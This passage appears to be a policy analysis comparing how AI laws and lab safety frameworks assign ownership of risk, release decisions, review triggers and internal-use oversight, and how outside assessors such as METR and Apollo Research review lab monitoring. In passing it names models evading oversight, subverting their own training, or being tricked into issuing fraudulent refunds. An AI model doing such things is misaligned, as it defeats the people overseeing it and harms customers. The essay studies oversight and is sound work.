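- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a policy on catastrophic or severe harm: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025); and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025).

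The company policies are voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break that law.

### The accountable owner

The Code of Practice is the most detailed. It requires companies that sign it to assign four jobs. Executives who run research and product development are responsible for the systemic risks their work creates. Someone else, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. A third person or body, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the arrangement works, and a board committee or similar body oversees it all. The person who monitors the risk may not also run research or product development. Uber's self-driving division would have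 broken this rule because its head of operations also managed safety.

The Code also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This comes close to providing the duty, knowledge and authority that are missing when nobody owns a risk. But the company can divide ownership among several executives, so a hazard that arises between research and product may still have no owner.

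Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, reviews major contracts and handles reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. This departs from the RACI rule of one Accountable person per task, and the policy contains no procedure to follow if they disagree. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the chief executive would presumably win.

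The policy also doesn't require the officer to be independent of research. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as it announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A senior scientist may understand the models better than anyone else, but also has a stake in their success. Thompson pointed out the same conflict between inside knowledge and independence.

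OpenAI's framework is clearer about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an appropriate governance body. An earlier version of its framework gave three councils as examples, but an outsider cannot tell from this which one would decide in a given case.

The three remaining documents assign responsibility mostly to companies. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its internal governance but need not appoint a particular officer. The AI Act holds the "provider", usually the company that developed the system, responsible for it, and requires the provider to document what its managers and staff are responsible for. A company that uses a high-risk system must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.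 From December 2027, this requirement should help the branch manager who had to answer for a lending system but could not switch it off.

The White House accord puts a committee at the top. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
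3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the others and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord's arrangement resembles the system of owners, validators and auditors that US bank regulators used to expect for financial models. Several groups check the controls, but the accord does not require an owner, meaning a named executive who answers for the model.

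### Stopping a release

None of the seven documents gives an independent safety office the power to block a release, as the US Navy's safety office can block a submarine's certification. European regulators can order a company to correct or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules, but in most cases the provider assesses its own system before it goes on sale. California can fine a developer but cannot block a launch. The White House accord "creates no new regulatory requirements", as Mascellino puts it, although President Trump called it morally binding.

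The remaining responsibility falls to the developers. A company that signs the Code of Practice may proceed only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable by criteria it sets itself. At Google DeepMind, if a model reaches a critical capability level, meaning it could cause severe harm without safeguards, the governance body must accept the case for its safety before release. At OpenAI, the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

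Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its commitment to delay has covered only highly capable models, and only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic may also pause in other cases, but it does not promise to.

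Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. The argument's weakness is that any developer can make it, and all of them can be right that the others would continue. It resembles the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, which Thompson rejected.

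The policy requires additional approval if the company relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and scaling officer. Ordinarily, the two officers make the decision, and the board and the Trust receive the report afterward.

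### What counts as a change

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way.

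Such a change can also move the legal responsibility. A customer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on the system
- substantially modifies the system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly ruled out converting its system to a high-risk use. This addresses one of the gaps revealed in interviews with engineers, where each company in the chain expects the next to check for harm. The rule helps only if the company making the change recognises that it has converted the system to a high-risk use.

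The European Commission has suggested that a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Connecting the model to a payment system takes no training, so the test would not cover the kind of growth that made it possible to steal refunds through the online shop's assistant.

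The Code of Practice comes closest to covering that kind of growth. It lists wider user access and new "affordances" (a model's tools and permissions) as examples of when a developer should run lighter tests. If new tools or uses seriously undermine the reasons for thinking a model safe, the developer must redo its assessment and, if the change is deliberate, finish before the change reaches the market. With some exceptions, the developer must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, which gives it a regular occasion to consider many small changes together.

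OpenAI's framework similarly requires a fresh evaluation when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by adding a major new feature, and the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It also requires one when a minor update turns out to make the model much more capable. Someone must first judge whether the old report still applies, and Boeing's engineers got that judgement wrong with MCAS.

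Anthropic relies mainly on scheduled reviews, publishing a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Giving an old model a new tool does not trigger this extra analysis, though a regular report might cover the change later.

From 2024, an earlier version of the policy explicitly counted small steps, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to prioritise running tests often over improving them. More frequent reviews can therefore catch growth sooner but assess it less well.

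SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The developer decides what counts as substantial but has to explain how it decides. The White House accord has no such trigger. It calls for monitoring during deployment, which could detect growth if the people doing it know what to look for.

### Models that stay inside the company

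Employees usually get a new model first. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally before giving it to a small set of customers. Staff used it for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. A review just before public release would have come after much of this expansion.

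California's SB 53 is the strongest of these public rules. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The AI Act covers high-risk systems that a company builds for its own use, but its duties for general-purpose models may not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess models throughout development, but it too concerns models bound for the European market.

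Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. Employees may have been using the model for some time before the company makes that determination. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review process before internal deployment, so the company's practice goes beyond this requirement. OpenAI's framework covers significant internal agents that substantially advance what its systems can do, and Google DeepMind's covers large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

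| Document | Who answers | Who can stop a release | Does scope expansion trigger a review? | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider; users appoint human overseers | The provider; regulators can order withdrawal | Yes, if it is a substantial modification | Yes, for a company's own high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Executives, with separate monitoring and audit | The company, by its own risk criteria | Yes, including new tools and wider access | During development of models for the EU market |
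| SB 53 | The developer; no required officer | The developer | Only if the model is substantially modified | Yes |
| White House accord | A board committee oversees; no named executive | Not specified | No set trigger | Not addressed separately |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; sometimes the board and Trust as well | By calendar, or for a much more capable model | Models with significantly greater risks |
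| OpenAI's framework | Chief executive or delegate | The same person; the board can reverse the decision | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply | Significant agents |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A governance body | The same body | Mainly through repeated tests of capability | Large-scale use of some models |

### The online shop's five steps

Suppose the invented online shop is in the EU and its assistant runs on an Anthropic model that is already on sale. Under the AI Act, the shop must tell visitors they are talking to an AI. Answering questions about orders is not a high-risk purpose, so step one needs no special assessment. Letting the assistant read customers' accounts, remember what they say, issue store credit and send emails does not make it high-risk either. Data protection law might require a separate assessment at steps two and three, but that assessment would cover personal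 information and might leave out refunds, which the assistant could not yet issue.

Anthropic's policy gives the same result. The model stays the same through all five steps, so none of them triggers an extra analysis. The next regular risk report would cover the model, but only for catastrophic risks, which don't include the theft of a $60 refund code.

The answer under the AI Act would change if the shop also let the assistant decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The system would then be high-risk, with the full set of duties applying from December 2027. The shop would have to manage the risks of the system as it stood, including its memory. An owner might then discover the false-address trick, but only because the shop had added an unrelated sixth feature.

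Most companies that expand an AI assistant are in the shop's position, and if they want new permissions to trigger a review, they will have to write that rule themselves. A law on high-risk AI or a policy on catastrophe can't reasonably be expected to stop petty fraud.

### Assessors inside the labs

Documents can assign a decision to someone, but they cannot show whether that person makes it or has the information to make it well. Anthropic's policy was in force while its bioweapon filters were off for contractors. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered these errors minor for that model but unacceptable for more capable ones.

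Outside assessors can check some of this. In October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models acting against their developers' intentions was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

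Their doubts about monitoring are the most relevant to ownership. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published documents would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, which many of the other controls depend on.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, like NASA's safety staff, the reviewers had no independent knowledge of the risk.

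Newer arrangements may give assessors more firsthand knowledge. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described assessments by the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

The access at OpenAI is narrower and temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six people will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own training or oversight, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;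 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI was not forced to do it.

A narrow scope makes sense for a first attempt, since a small team cannot study everything in four months. But a hazard could fall outside all four assignments, just as it can fall outside the responsibilities of four product teams. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which would let readers look for such gaps.

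Assessors inside the company can also look earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model miss dangers from internal use, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model. For example, some risks depend on whether a company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo sells monitoring software and has an interest in deeper access, but the filters that were off for Anthropic's contractors support its point.

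None of these assessors is responsible for managing the risk. They can gather information and must report what they find, but the published terms do not let them halt a launch. Their influence depends on whether a bad report would embarrass the company or persuade its executives. This may be the right arrangement, because an assessor who helped decide on launches would later have to judge its own decisions. But it means that someone inside the company must be assigned to answer each finding.

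The White House accord could make outside checks routine at six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and an auditor hired in December may have no agreed minimum standard to audit against until the end of January.

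Even with good access, an assessor and a company can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had revised its definition of the main threshold for automated research that same month, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under its policy, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that main threshold, and outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic decides that one has and also heavily redacts the public report. However, the Trust can ask for a review at any time, whether or not anyone agrees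 that a threshold has been crossed.
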